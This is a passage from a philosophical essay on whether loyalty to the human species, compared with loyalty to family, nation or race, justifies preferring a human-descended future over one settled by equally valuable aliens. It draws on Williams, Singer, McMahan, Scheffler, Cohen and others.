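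Many impartial moralists explain their view using an imaginary observer who knows everything and favours no one. Williams takes a simple version, in which the observer is against suffering and "takes on" all of it equally, so that a stranger's pain is as vivid to the observer as a friend's is to us. Williams thinks that even a few seconds of this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really let it guide her actions would annihilate the planet if she could. It is therefore no defect in us that we can't care equally about all the suffering in the world, since we couldn't stay sane if we did.

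Singer and Savulescu both object that this is an argument against negative utilitarianism, the view that our only aim should be to minimise suffering. Singer has never held that view. An observer who also took on the world's happiness would have plenty to encourage him. In Singer's opinion, only an extreme pessimist would expect this observer to want the planet gone.

Grau thinks Williams chose the simplest version because his point applies to all of them. The added pleasures would hardly console anyone who truly felt all that agony. Grau compares this to the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Alyosha says he would refuse to make everyone happy if it meant torturing one small child to death. He also recalls that when a friend told Wittgenstein she felt like a dog that had been run over, Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she didn't know how such a dog feels. Grau suggests that philosophers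 who talk calmly about what the observer would want deserve much the same answer.

Perhaps they do, but an impartialist doesn't need an observer who feels everyone's suffering. A doctor who sorts the injured after a train crash gives each patient's life equal weight, and she would do it much worse if she felt every fracture. Savulescu offers Singer as proof that a person can try to care about all suffering equally and still carry on. Grau replies that Singer recognises a duty only in a distant, intellectual way. Such recognition is enough for choosing between two futures. Besides, if the lives in both futures are equally good and contain similar pains, an observer who felt them all would suffer as much in one as in the other, so his suffering would give him no reason to prefer the humans.

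### "Which side are you on?"

Williams starts with the easiest cases, in which aliens come to destroy us or eat us. Robert Nozick argued that if our intelligence entitles us to eat animals, then aliens as far above us in intelligence as we are above animals would be entitled to eat us. Williams replies that if they tried, it would be crazy to stop and debate their rights. He then turns to a harder case, in which the aliens are benevolent but have faces that seethe with what look like worms, and would like to live rather closely with us.

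Williams then imagines aliens who are reasonably good-looking, very kind, and much more successful than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned from long experience that too much attachment to one's species or culture leads to instability and injustice, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our peculiarities. Williams expects humans to split into collaborators and resisters, and he suspects that the utilitarians would collaborate. The resisters would organise under a slogan such as "Defend humanity".

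He compares the resisters to Basque separatists. Loyalty to one's people is an ethical concept, even though "Basque" isn't, and Williams thinks that loyalty to one's species is an ethical concept of the same sort. We already use it whenever we give someone special consideration because she is human. We have never had to spell it out, since no other creature on Earth could apply it to its own kind. The survey participants who thought that an Atlan should rescue its fellow Atlan seem to have applied the concept to another species without difficulty.

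Williams claims that this loyalty is *coherent*, but he grants that people can argue about its merits and that movements built on group loyalty often bring lies and violence. He also notices that critically minded people tend to approve of such loyalty in subordinate groups and disapprove of it in dominant ones. Much of the Basque comparison's appeal comes from this tendency, because we picture a small people trying not to disappear into a larger one. In the test case neither side is absorbing the other, so anyone who sympathises with the resisters as underdogs has to set that sympathy aside.

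Williams's argument ends with the view, held by some philosophers, that correct moral principles are those that any rational being could share. Such principles needn't favour the collaborators, since they might recommend no more than a non-aggression pact and keeping well apart. But if we do have to live together, the aliens may be able to show that our prejudices cause injustice, and then the collaborators are right. Williams then supposes that the aliens study our history and decide that the prejudices are incurable, and that nothing here will improve until we are removed. Someone who believes in universal principles might want to refuse. Williams doesn't see how she could be sure that her refusal wasn't just another self-serving prejudice, and he thinks the only question left to ask her is "Which side are you on?"

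Singer answered Williams's question in a short reply published in 2009. He said he was on the side that does what is right. He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could find our removal necessary to prevent something much worse, but said that if it really were necessary, we should overrule our tribal instincts and accept it. Savulescu answers less directly, saying that we could justifiably resist out of self-interest, which can give us reasons that compete with morality. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams wanted to know whether a universal morality could itself justify resistance.

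An impartial morality could justify fighting the aliens, provided that it includes rights. Someone may believe that every person, of whatever species, has a right not to be killed in order to improve the world. She can fight the aliens and still be impartial, because she gives equal weight to everyone's rights. She can check whether she is only being self-serving by imagining the reverse case, in which wise and peaceable humans decide to remove a quarrelsome alien species. If she would defend the aliens in that case, she isn't resisting them in the original one out of favouritism towards her own kind.

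Williams's ending is a serious problem for utilitarians, who can oppose our removal only if its harms outweigh its benefits. Singer at least accepts this consequence. But the story doesn't show that we need species loyalty to resist. We recoil from the aliens' plan mainly because they mean to get rid of people who are already alive, and a plan to get rid of any other harmless people would be just as bad.

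### The alien fleet

Scott Alexander separates the two ideas more cleanly in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a post about replacement by AI on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably they are conscious and have hopes and dreams of their own. Alexander bets that even people who don't mind whether the future is human would say we should stop the aliens if we could do it with some clever trick, such as a microbe or a computer virus.

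He then asks whether this is speciesist, and answers by comparing us to Native Americans, who didn't want English colonists to wipe them out. It would be very strange to call them racists for that. Their basic rights to life, liberty and property justified them, and the same rights justify us in fighting the fleet.

The comparison is a good one because the colonists and their victims were all human. Loyalty to the species gave no reason to favour either side, yet the victims were entitled to resist, so self-defence can be justified without it. Such loyalty also can't justify aggression. If a human fleet set out to exterminate the inhabitants of a peaceful alien planet, a decent human being would hope that it failed.

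Loyalty might still decide whom to help. Imagine the fleet attacks the Earth and an equally populous alien planet at the same time, and a human crew, safely away from both, can defend only one. Both populations are innocent and have the same right to life, so their rights don't settle which planet the crew should defend. If the crew chooses the Earth because its people are human, it acts on loyalty, much like a rescuer who can save only one of two people with equal claims to rescue from a fire.

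Suppose instead that the aliens kill nobody. They want to live in our part of the galaxy after we are gone, and they offer each of us a long and comfortable life in return for having no children. If they sterilised people in secret or threatened those who refused, they would be violating rights, and we could resist them as we would the fleet. But if the offer is honest and anyone can refuse it, there is no attack, so we can't appeal to self-defence to justify resisting them.

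A woman who wants children has a reason of her own to turn the offer down, but her neighbour, who never wanted any, gives up nothing by accepting. If the neighbour still hesitates because there would be no more human beings, she is moved by something other than her rights or plans, and loyalty seems the right name for it. This variation is closest to the test case, in which the last generation also voluntarily gives up having children. It also suggests that loyalty is a modest reason. Few of us think that a woman owes it to her nation to have children, even if the nation is dying out, so it would be odd if she owed it to her species. Loyalty might lead the neighbour to refuse the aliens' payment or to help other people raise families, but it is hard to see whom she would wrong by accepting.

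It would also be unfair to accuse her of hating humanity, since a person can be fond of human beings, wish all the living ones well, and not mind who comes after them. Williams warns that people who hope to justify every human attitude to some higher authority risk ending in self-hatred, and perhaps some of them do.

Finally, suppose that the aliens settle galaxies that humans will never reach. They never meet us, and our descendants do exactly as well as they would have otherwise. Loyalty to humans then gives us no reason to regret that the aliens exist. A father's love gives him a reason to put his daughter first when she and another child need the same thing, but not to mind that a stranger's child is happy in a city his daughter will never visit. A loyal human could be glad that the aliens exist. Anyone who is sorry about it must also believe something else, for example that alien lives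 are worth less than ours, or that the universe was meant for us. Williams's essay doesn't support such beliefs, since he begins it by giving up the idea that the universe has any interest in us.

If humans could one day have reached those galaxies, there would be something to compete for, and loyalty could make a difference again.

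## Whether humanity is enough like a family

A mother who puts her own child first and a racist who puts his own race first both favour someone because of a relation to themselves, but almost nobody objects to the mother. A defence of loyalty to humans therefore has to explain why parenthood justifies favouritism and shared race doesn't, and then show that sharing a species is more like being a parent than like sharing a race.

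In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) arranges such relations along a spectrum. Nearly everyone agrees that the tie between parent and child matters in itself. Belonging to the animal kingdom seems not to matter at all, since nobody feels loyal to a jellyfish as a fellow animal. Contemporary liberals, at least, consider shared race a pernicious ground for loyalty. McMahan puts shared species next to race because both are purely biological relations between individuals who may have nothing else in common. Whether he is right depends on why putting family first is justified, and philosophers disagree about that.

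### What makes a family tie count

One account bases partiality on the projects of the person who is partial. Williams argued, in work on a different subject, that some of our projects help to make us who we are and give our lives meaning. Lange explains that such a project must involve sustained activity towards a goal, since otherwise it would be only a wish or a preference. Bringing up a daughter qualifies, and so may a long friendship or years in an independence movement. But people may usually give up their projects, as a drummer does when he sells his drums, so the account has difficulty explaining why a father who loses interest in his daughter wrongs her. Scheffler (2004), in *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, accepts both projects and relationships as sources of legitimate partiality, but argues for an important asymmetry between them, which the drummer and the father illustrate.

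An epidemiologist who has spent forty years trying to keep humanity going has a project that gives her a reason to choose the human-descended future, but most people have no project on that scale. Some white separatists have also built their lives around their race, so an account based on projects either implies that they have a reason to favour it or has to be limited to worthwhile projects. If it is limited in that way, we still need to know whether favouring humans is worthwhile.

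The father's case suggests that the relationship itself gives him his reason. Niko Kolodny, who holds a view of this kind, compares a traveller who gets help from a different stranger at each stage of a journey, thanking each and moving on, with one who gets the same help from a single companion. Only the second has reason to keep caring about someone after the debts are paid. Kolodny thinks a long history of encounters calls for a response that resembles the gratitude or respect each encounter called for, but goes beyond their sum. He also allows for solidarity between people who share a history or situation, such as having attended the same school or worked on a cure for cancer.

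Personal encounters explain loyalty to family and friends, but not to the species, since no one has met more than a tiny fraction of humanity. A shared situation looks more promising as a basis for loyalty to the species. Every human being is born helpless, grows old and knows that she will die, though all this may be true of the aliens as well. People of one race can also share a situation. Black Americans whom banks have refused a mortgage because of their colour surely have a reason for solidarity, but that reason comes from what others did to them and doesn't extend to everyone who merely looks like them.

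Brewer-Davis, in *Partiality and the Significance of Shared History*, objects that Kolodny never explains why encounters matter. She proposes that they matter because two people who spend time together influence each other's minds. Friends of twenty years, for example, have changed how each other thinks. This improves the account of friendship but makes loyalty to humans harder to justify, because you and a stranger on another continent have influenced each other hardly more than you and an alien have.

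*Partiality* (Keller 2013) instead grounds reasons for partiality in the individual's own value. A man who sees his wife drowning is thinking about her, and it would be odd if his reason for jumping in were a fact about his projects or their marriage. On this view her value gives him the reason, and the marriage only explains why it is a reason for him in particular. People of equal value can therefore make different demands on different people. Lange reports the objection that this explains partiality away, because it seems to deny that strangers have a claim on us. The view has another drawback for the choice between futures. If humans and aliens are equally valuable, we need to know whether a shared species, like a marriage, can explain why the value of humans gives us in particular a reason to favour them. The theory alone doesn't settle this for species or for race.

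Cottingham, who thinks that "goodness grows from the inside outwards", judges ties by their place in a good life. Pugh and colleagues report his test as follows. A partiality is justified if we can plausibly claim that it belongs in all or most blueprints for human flourishing. Love of family and friends passes easily, but partiality to one's own race or sex fails because the evidence suggests that people have more chance to flourish without it. Pugh and colleagues find this too dependent on how things happen to have turned out, since racism would pass the test in a world where it made people flourish. We have no such evidence about species, because nobody has ever been able to stop favouring humans over equally capable aliens. The test as stated also counts only *human* flourishing, so a policy of seizing the aliens' planets might pass it.

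| What justifies partiality | Family | Friends | Nation | Race | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A project central to one's life | usually | usually | for some people | for committed racists, unless projects must be worthwhile | for a few people |
| A history of encounters, or a common situation | yes | yes | through common institutions | through common experiences such as discrimination | weakly, if at all |
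| The individual's value, which a relationship makes a reason for us | yes | yes | unclear | the theory alone doesn't say | the theory alone doesn't say |
| A place in human flourishing | yes | yes | disputed | no | unknown |

Species is a weaker basis for loyalty than family on every account, and on some it is hard to distinguish from race. If loyalty requires people to have met, worked together or shaped one another, that rules out loyalty to race, but also to nearly all of humanity. If we loosen the requirement enough to cover a human stranger on the other side of the world, it may also allow loyalty to race. A defender can't just say that loyalty to humans feels right and loyalty to race doesn't, because, as Singer (2004) points out in *Outsiders*, thinkers in many times and places found it obvious that they had special obligations to their own race or religion.

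### The two burning buildings again

Pugh and colleagues use two rescue cases to look for a position between these. They think the rescuer in Case One must save the extraterrestrial and not the unconscious human, because of the extraterrestrial's own value. Anyone else who arrived at the fire would have the same reason, so Pugh and colleagues don't see her choice as partiality towards persons, meaning loyalty to a fellow thinking being.

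In Case Two, where an ordinary human replaces the unconscious one, they argue that if the rescuer is justified in choosing the human, her reason must come from how the human is related to her. But they say only that it seems plausible that she may choose the human.

The rescuer may save the human, but this doesn't yet show that she has a reason to be partial to humans. When two strangers have equal claims and there is time to save only one, a rescuer does nothing wrong whichever she saves. She could pick the human just as she could pick whoever was nearer the stairs. But her reason matters. An employer may likewise hire either of two equally good candidates, but not because one is white. Case Two doesn't settle whether "because she's human" is a good reason or one that a decent rescuer would be ashamed of.

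The drowning brother is a better test, because saving him means letting two strangers die. The equivalent case for species puts two extraterrestrials in the second room. If sharing a species were much like being brothers, it would be permissible for the rescuer to leave both of them and save the human, which is hard to believe. A defender may answer that shared species could still be a weak reason to favour the human, even if it doesn't outweigh a life. That is fair, but then we need other evidence that this reason exists.

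Perhaps fires are the wrong place to look for loyalty to humanity. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* similarly argues that national partiality, unlike partiality to family, applies only in some contexts, and grants that favouring compatriots seems unjustified in many forced choices between lives. A Norwegian lifeguard shouldn't rescue Norwegian swimmers first, but Norway may spend its oil money on Norwegian pensions. Many Norwegians who would never choose between swimmers by nationality also hope that Norway will still exist in two hundred years. If loyalty to humanity resembles loyalty to a nation, its proper context might be the question of whether humanity continues at all.

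### A history in common

Pugh and colleagues propose that this loyalty is grounded in a shared biological and cultural history, an idea they develop partly from G.A. Cohen's defence of cherishing what already exists. They agree with McMahan that it is difficult to see how belonging to a species could matter in itself. They suggest that what matters is humans' common history of developing the capacities that make them persons. We share earlier parts of our biological history with chimpanzees, but only other humans share the part in which those capacities developed. The extraterrestrial has equally good capacities but developed them through a separate history.

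Hurka, in *The justification of national partiality*, asks whether favouring compatriots is more like favouring one's family or one's race, and he also appeals to the value of a shared history. Members of a nation have usually done a good deal together. Norwegians who have never met have paid for the same hospitals, voted in the same elections and lived under the same laws. Humanity as a whole has done very little together. The eradication of smallpox is perhaps the best example of a joint achievement, and for most of history people on different continents didn't know that the others existed. Much of what they did after finding out was conquest, which on Kolodny's account calls for guilt and reparation, not loyalty. Brewer-Davis doubts that bad encounters always cancel good ones. Her example is a pair of pirates, one of whom nurses the other through scurvy and gets a hand-carved peg-leg in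 return. Likewise, conquest may not cancel the good that people have done for one another.

The proposal deals well with race. Every human population has the capacities in question, and the history that produced them isn't divided by race, so a white separatist can't claim that history for white people. Culture is harder to handle. Writing and algebra developed in particular places, and if sharing a cultural history is a reason for loyalty, sharing more of it should be a stronger reason. A Frenchman would then have more reason to favour other Europeans than to favour humans in general. Pugh and colleagues could accept that, but it is an awkward result for a theory meant to separate loyalty to humans from narrower favouritism.

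Ancestry has the same problem. Grau (2015), in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, quotes McMahan's concession in *The Ethics of Killing* that if bare biological parenthood matters, then membership of the same species might matter too. McMahan immediately adds that it could hardly matter more than race does, which seems right. Suppose a man learns at fifty that he has a grown daughter he has never met. Many of us would feel that he has some reason to take an interest in her, though much less than if he had brought her up. Two random human beings are also related, but very distantly. If such distant kinship gives them a slight reason to favour each other, closer kinship gives a stronger one, so people would have more reason to favour those whose ancestors came from the same valley than to favour their species.

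It is also a stretch to say that we *share* the history in which language and reasoning developed. Friends share a past because they were both there, but no one alive helped to develop the capacity for language. We only inherited it. Our common history is like that of two cousins who have never met but have the same grandparents. Perhaps that counts for something, but it isn't the kind of history that Kolodny's companions have.

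Suppose the rescuer can save only one of two other strangers, both perfectly nice. One is Superman, who was born on Krypton and grew up in Kansas. The other is a woman born to human parents but raised from birth by aliens on a distant planet, and she has never heard of the Earth. Unlike Superman, she shares our biological history but not our culture. It isn't obvious that the rescuer should feel closer to her. People who feel closer to Superman care more about shared culture than shared biology, which would matter a great deal if AIs turned out to be heirs to human culture.

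Jaquet's argument against indirect defences of speciesism implies that if history is what counts, it justifies favouring those who share that history, whatever their species. Pugh and colleagues can accept this, because they have already given up the claim that species matters as such and instead defend loyalty to a lineage and its culture. In the test case, species overlaps with lineage and culture closely enough that both favour the human-descended future. But anyone who chooses that future out of this loyalty should give shared lineage and culture as her reason, rather than "they're human".

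In *The Relevance of Speciesism to Life Sciences Practices*, Wertheimer takes the comparison with a family more literally. He says that our species tends towards an ideal of itself as a single family, in which birth makes everyone a brother or sister whom the others must look after. He thinks people were wrong to let race matter, because whites, blacks and Asians can be equal partners in politics, business and religion, so their racial history is no reason for treating them differently. But the aliens in the test case could be equal partners too. They can keep promises and hold us to ours, and Wertheimer expects our courts would readily recognise such beings as persons. If the possibility of partnership shows that race shouldn't matter, it seems to show the same about species. He could reply that brothers stay brothers even when outsiders make excellent partners, but a racist could say the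 same about members of his own race.

### How much a weak reason does

Pugh and colleagues call their suggestion tentative. They note that Cottingham and Scheffler doubt whether their own views of partiality can support loyalty to humanity, and they worry that it may be speciesism under another name.

They also raise the possibility that such loyalty can only break ties. In that case, the chooser would have to pick the aliens even if alien lives contained just 10.01 units of welfare and human lives contained 10. McMahan says that species membership could at most justify doing "marginally more" for humans, which allows slightly more than tie-breaking. If "marginally" meant giving human welfare 5% extra weight, the chooser could favour the humans until alien lives passed 10.5 units. On his view, doing this extra for humans would also not change what we owe to everyone else.

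A weak preference may still do serious harm when many people share it. Lange describes a general objection to special duties, that once A and B become friends, C loses whenever either of them must choose between helping the other and helping C. Suppose one alien lives in a human city where every nurse, landlord and employer treats him as an equal and uses species only to break ties. Whenever he tied with a human for the last hospital bed or the last flat, he would lose, and after years of this he would reasonably feel that he wasn't an equal. Tie-breaking by race would be wrong for this reason even if everyone who did it were kind. The objection doesn't apply to the choice between futures, because that choice happens once and the rejected aliens never exist. So loyalty to humans may be more defensible there than in everyday life in a mixed society.

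McMahan has another reason for thinking that a shared species can't matter much. In another passage that Grau quotes, he says that nationality gives people a sense of belonging and raises their self-esteem, whereas being human doesn't, because it "does not significantly differentiate us from anything else". This observation applies to a world without aliens. If we lived alongside the Atlans, being human would differentiate us from them, and people might soon take pride in it. Grau replies that humanity already matters to us in this way, and that someone arguing against nationalism will naturally plead "But we are all human beings!" The plea is powerful, but it is meant to persuade a nationalist to care about more people, and if aliens were present, the same words could be an excuse for leaving them out.

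### Being human as a reason in itself

On these arguments, being human would matter because of something underlying it. Kieran Setiya's *Humanism* defends the bolder view that being human in itself gives people a claim on us that other animals lack.

Unlike every account based on relationships or history, the view has the advantage of leaving nobody out. A newborn baby has no projects, a hermit may have no friends, and a person with a very severe cognitive disability may never take part in the culture that is supposed to unite us. But each of them is a human being, which is all Setiya's humanist needs to know. Wertheimer argues that we shouldn't ask for more, because if favouring humans is a fundamental principle of our morality, we couldn't derive it from some other property that humans have without making that property fundamental instead. Kumar, in *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance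 of Being Human*, also argues that there are more plausible ways for species membership to matter than McMahan allows.

However, Setiya is comparing humans with other animals, and a humanist can hold that being human is sufficient for full moral standing but not necessary. The aliens could have the same standing because they are persons. In that case humanism gives the chooser no reason to prefer either future. To justify preferring the human one, she has to add that being human counts for something beyond being a person.

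If being human counts for everybody, an alien rescuer also ought to save a human before one of her own kind, and an alien who loves her own people is making a moral mistake. Few participants in the Atlan survey believed that an alien should save the human first. If being human counts only for humans, then sharing a species is what matters, and we must ask again how that differs from sharing a race.

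Some philosophers argue instead that all humans have the same status, including those who can't reason, because they belong to a kind whose normal members can. McMahan objects by imagining that every human is born sinful and deserves Hell unless Jesus saves them, but that God inexplicably leaves the sin out of one woman, who has never heard of Jesus. McMahan says a just God would judge her by what she is, not by what her kind is normally like. Even if his objection fails, the argument doesn't support favouring humans over the aliens, because normal members of the aliens' kind reason just as well.

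So even the boldest claim for humanity gives little reason to favour the human future in the test case unless it becomes a claim about what humans owe *one another*. Defenders of that form of species loyalty should welcome one of its consequences.

### What aliens may do in return

If a human may favour humans because they are her own kind, an alien may favour aliens for the same reason. Both can accept the principle that if an act will benefit a member of *p*'s species, then *p* has a reason to do it. This principle gives a human a reason to favour the human-descended future and an alien a reason to favour the alien one. These reasons don't contradict each other, just as two chess players can each have a reason to win. Neither player thinks the other is mistaken in trying, and neither has to believe that the world would be better if she won.

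McMahan makes the same point with Martians. If severely impaired humans are entitled to better treatment than animals only because of their special relation to other humans, then Martians, who lack that relation, have no such reason to treat them better. Martians might still have an indirect reason, out of respect for the humans who care about those who are impaired, much as we have a reason to be kind to other people's pets. This is a serious objection to resting anyone's basic rights on loyalty, but it doesn't count against the chooser, because she can hold that all persons have the same rights against everybody and that loyalty adds further reasons.

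Scheffler is therefore right that legitimate partiality needn't conflict with the universality of ethics. But even a racist rule can be universal. *Morality and Personal Relationships* gives the example of a racist who says that white people should get better treatment and that she would accept this rule even if she weren't white. The chapter replies that a general rule can still pick out something morally irrelevant. Another racist might say that whites should favour whites and blacks should favour blacks, which is also a symmetrical rule but describes segregation.

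The symmetry test thus identifies people who claim loyalty for themselves but call it prejudice in others. Some of the survey participants may have done this when they wanted humans to save humans more often than they wanted Atlans to save Atlans. Someone who passes the test still has to show that the relation between humans is worth being loyal to.

### When both want the same galaxies

A principle that gives humans and aliens matching reasons to favour their own kind doesn't determine who should give way when only one can succeed. Similarly, two mothers may each reasonably apply for the last place at a good school. Neither has to withdraw, but someone still has to decide which child gets it.

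Suppose that humans and aliens both reach a region of 100 galaxies. Each galaxy would hold the same amount of good whoever settled it. A loyal human counts each human galaxy as 1.5 and each alien galaxy as 1. A loyal alien does the reverse. In the last row of the table, a war leaves 20 galaxies uninhabitable and humans holding the other 80.

| Outcome | Value to a loyal human | Value to a loyal alien | Value to an impartial observer |
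|---|---|---|---|
| Humans settle all 100 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Each settles 50 | 125 | 125 | 100 |
| Aliens settle all 100 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Humans win a war | 120 | 80 | 80 |

Loyalty makes the two sides rank the three peaceful outcomes in opposite orders, although the impartial observer thinks all three equally good. But the human does better by sharing equally than by winning the war, even if she is certain to win and ignores everyone who would die in it. If the war ruined more than a third of the region, she would do better to let the aliens have everything. These results depend on her loyalty being weak, so a species with weaker loyalty to itself is safer to live next to. Someone who counted each human galaxy as worth 10 alien ones would prefer a certain victory to an equal division unless the war ruined more than 45 of the 100 galaxies.

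If both sides reach an empty region at the same time with equal claims, dividing it seems the natural answer. Each can accept this without conceding that the other's lives matter more, and each would probably have agreed to it before knowing which side would be stronger. But giving each side half assumes that species are the right units to count. If humanity's descendants had split into five species, it would be strange to give them five shares out of six. Dividing by population avoids this problem but rewards whichever side bred faster before they met. Earlier settlement may be a stronger basis for a claim than species or population, since people who have lived in a region for ten thousand years are in a different position from two fleets arriving at an empty one.

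Equal division may also produce less good than leaving the whole region to the aliens, as it would if alien lives there contained 11 units of welfare and human lives 10. A strict impartialist would object to this loss, but a loyal human could accept it, and so could anyone who thinks a fair share is worth having even when someone else would make better use of it.

Humans and aliens can't share the region in the test case, because only one civilization settles it. If both already existed and wanted the region, a lottery would be the fair procedure, because it would give each an equal chance. But the aliens will exist only if the chooser picks their future, so she treats nobody unfairly by not holding a lottery.

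## Whether loyalty reaches descendants who do not yet exist

A mother who saves her own drowning daughter before a stranger's is loyal to a particular person, who would otherwise die. The chooser in the test case has no such person to save, because she is deciding which people will ever exist.

Even if possible people have a claim to be brought into existence, that gives the chooser no reason to favour a trillion possible humans, because a trillion possible aliens would have the same claim. She needs something that ties her to the possible humans only. Philosophers disagree about whether possible people have such a claim. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick have both argued that the fact that many people with good lives would never be born doesn't make human extinction wrong, and Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) dispute their arguments in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*.

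### Wanting a child of one's own

Many people seem to be partial to children who don't exist yet. Douglas, in *Parental Partiality and Future Children*, describes a couple who win £10,000 in a lottery while planning to have a child. They save the money for the child's education instead of giving it to a charity that helps educate poor children in Africa. Douglas thinks that, by common-sense standards, this couple may favour their future child as much as parents may favour an existing one, but that the usual justifications for partiality give the couple less support.

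Love attaches to a particular individual. Suppose a clinic is about to fertilise one of Arama's eggs with Bram's sperm. You phone Bram and delay him, so he gives his sample fifteen minutes late and a different sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and Arama and Bram wouldn't feel that they had lost anyone. But they would be distraught if someone swapped their baby for an equally charming one a year later. Before conception, they were attached to the prospect of having a child, but not yet to a particular child.

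The chooser wouldn't mind if a different trillion people were born more than a thousand years from now, as long as they were human. Her preference is therefore more like wanting to have a child than like loving a particular child.

There is nothing wrong with wanting a child of one's own when other people will have equally happy ones. If two couples hope for the last treatment a clinic can offer this year, neither is prejudiced against the other's child. But most of what justifies each couple's wish is the life they would have with the child they raise. Douglas accepts that a future relationship of this kind can give people reasons before the child exists. Saving money before a birth, for example, may help parents and child to love each other later, or help the parents meet their obligations to the child. Someone who chooses a human future over an alien one does not have these reasons, because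 she will never meet the people she favours or owe them what parents owe their children.

A closer comparison is a man who donates sperm anonymously and hopes that the clinic will use his sample rather than another donor's. The resulting child will be equally happy either way, and the man will never hear about it. We wouldn't blame him for hoping, but his reason seems slight. Douglas takes a similar view of genetic ties and shared membership of a species or nation. He thinks they may justify some partiality, even before a child is conceived, but finds it implausible that they give reasons as strong as a parent's.

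Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu point out in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* that nobody is harmed by not being created. They conclude that, with no such harm to outweigh, partiality too weak to justify putting existing humans before other existing persons might still guide us when we decide what sort of beings to create.

### Loyalty to humanity instead of to future people

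The chooser could also say that she is loyal to humanity, which exists now, and that she cares about future people because humanity can't continue without them. Samuel Scheffler, who has developed this idea furthest, asks you in *The Afterlife* (2012) to suppose that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. We would be dismayed, and few of us would say that it didn't matter because we wouldn't be there, or first add up the joys and torments that the asteroid would end. Much of what we do would also seem less worth doing. Cancer research, for instance, may take decades to succeed, and even an immediate cure would help patients only for a short time.

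The asteroid also kills people we love, so it is hard to tell what else dismays us. P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* avoids this problem because everyone in it becomes infertile but nobody dies early. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) describe how her characters lose interest even in food, sex and art.

Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, concludes that our existing attachments give us strong reasons to want the chain of human generations to continue. Hilary Greaves, who reviewed the book, lists four kinds:

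- Reasons of interest: many of our activities would be worth less if nobody came after us.
- Reasons of love: we love humanity, and love makes us want to keep its object from harm.
- Reasons of valuation: singing, jokes and friendship would disappear if humanity did.
- Reasons of reciprocity: future people depend on us, and the value of our lives depends on them.

The reasons of interest and reciprocity lose most of their force in the test case, because humanity lasts another thousand years in either future. A scientist who cures a cancer next year will help some forty generations of patients in either case. Scheffler says that human life will end eventually, and knowing this doesn't stop us working. It is hard to see why an end a thousand years away should spoil what we do today.

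Reasons of valuation don't clearly favour humans, since the aliens will have friendships and probably humour, and might even carry on our traditions. Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, imagines aliens crash-landing among the last old people in James's story. The aliens are soon arguing about whether Hamlet was mad, and one helps a man with his collection of beer-bottle caps. Crocker thinks the old people would then regret the end of their species less, which would mean that much of what they wanted to save was their culture.

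That leaves love. Wallace examines Scheffler's claim that we love humanity, and argues that we love it as a species with a long history of cultural and personal meanings. This love makes us care whether there are future generations, but it isn't direct concern for the individuals in them. Similarly, a football supporter may hope that her club still exists in two hundred years without having any feelings about the people who will play for it then. This explains why the chooser can prefer a human future and not mind which humans live in it.

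Greaves objects that such answers only shift the question. If we worry about future generations because we love humanity, we can ask why we should love humanity. She suspects that we love it because we recognise that future people matter. If so, that love gives the chooser no reason to favour humans, since the aliens would matter just as much. If the chooser's love doesn't depend on that recognition, it can favour humans, but it needs some other defence against the comparison with racism, however deep the asteroid case shows it to be.

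### Debts to the dead

Unlike future people, the dead have existed, so a debt to them would be owed to somebody. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard consider humanity unanimously deciding to bring about its own extinction. On some plausible views this would wrong nobody, but they argue it would wrong those of our forebears who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, by making their sacrifices less worthwhile.

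If they are right, the last generation in the alien future does something wrong by deciding to have no children, even though everyone agrees to it. The debt also seems to favour humans over aliens, since the people who made these sacrifices presumably had human descendants in mind.

Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that the argument is ambiguous about what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that it assumes without support that being brought into existence is an important benefit. The ambiguity matters greatly in the test case. Suppose a soldier died in 1944 so that his children could grow up in a free country, and they and their own children did. If humanity comes to a peaceful end in a thousand years, it seems odd to say that his sacrifice was partly wasted.

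Some people did work for a future without limit. Many of the masons who built medieval cathedrals knew they would never see them finished, and they may have expected people to worship there until the end of the world. But if we owed them the future they had in mind, we would also owe it to them to keep their faith. We think we are free to drop most of the projects we inherit from the dead, though perhaps not without regret. A debt to past generations therefore gives the chooser some reason to want humanity to last, but probably not one that keeps growing with the length of its future.

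### Keeping what we already have

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. His example is a college that teaches only undergraduates. Some new professors want to admit doctoral students, which would improve the undergraduates' education. An older colleague might reasonably object that the college would lose its identity. The example suits humanity because humanity, like a college, outlives its individual members.

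Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing existing things, which Pugh and colleagues illustrate with a pyramid and a table. Even if we could build a finer pyramid on the site of the Great Pyramid of Giza, we would have reason to leave the old one standing. Cohen calls this particular valuing, and anyone can value the pyramid this way. A family may keep a battered dining table because of the conversations they have had around it. This is personal valuing, and it gives the family a reason that visitors don't have. Cohen thought we had both kinds of reason to preserve human beings, because they have a certain value and because "they are us".

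Savulescu has argued that this may be just status quo bias, the tendency to favour the way things are because they are that way. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for this bias. If someone opposes a change in one direction and also opposes a change in the opposite direction, she should explain why things are best as they are.

The test is good at exposing mistakes about what is best, but Cohen's conservative need not believe that the present is best. The family, for example, knows that a new table would be sturdier. Jacob Nebel has argued that someone with such conservative values can rationally favour the status quo. We would probably have cherished a different table if we had grown up around it, but the same is true of our friends, and few of us value friendship less for that reason.

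Cohen's view has a different drawback for someone choosing between the two futures. He wanted to keep human beings much as they are, and said he wouldn't want genetic engineering to remove all our bad features, such as envy, because they are part of the package we cherish. But the human-descended future allows any amount of change, so someone who loves that package may find little of it in either future.

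### A thousand generations later

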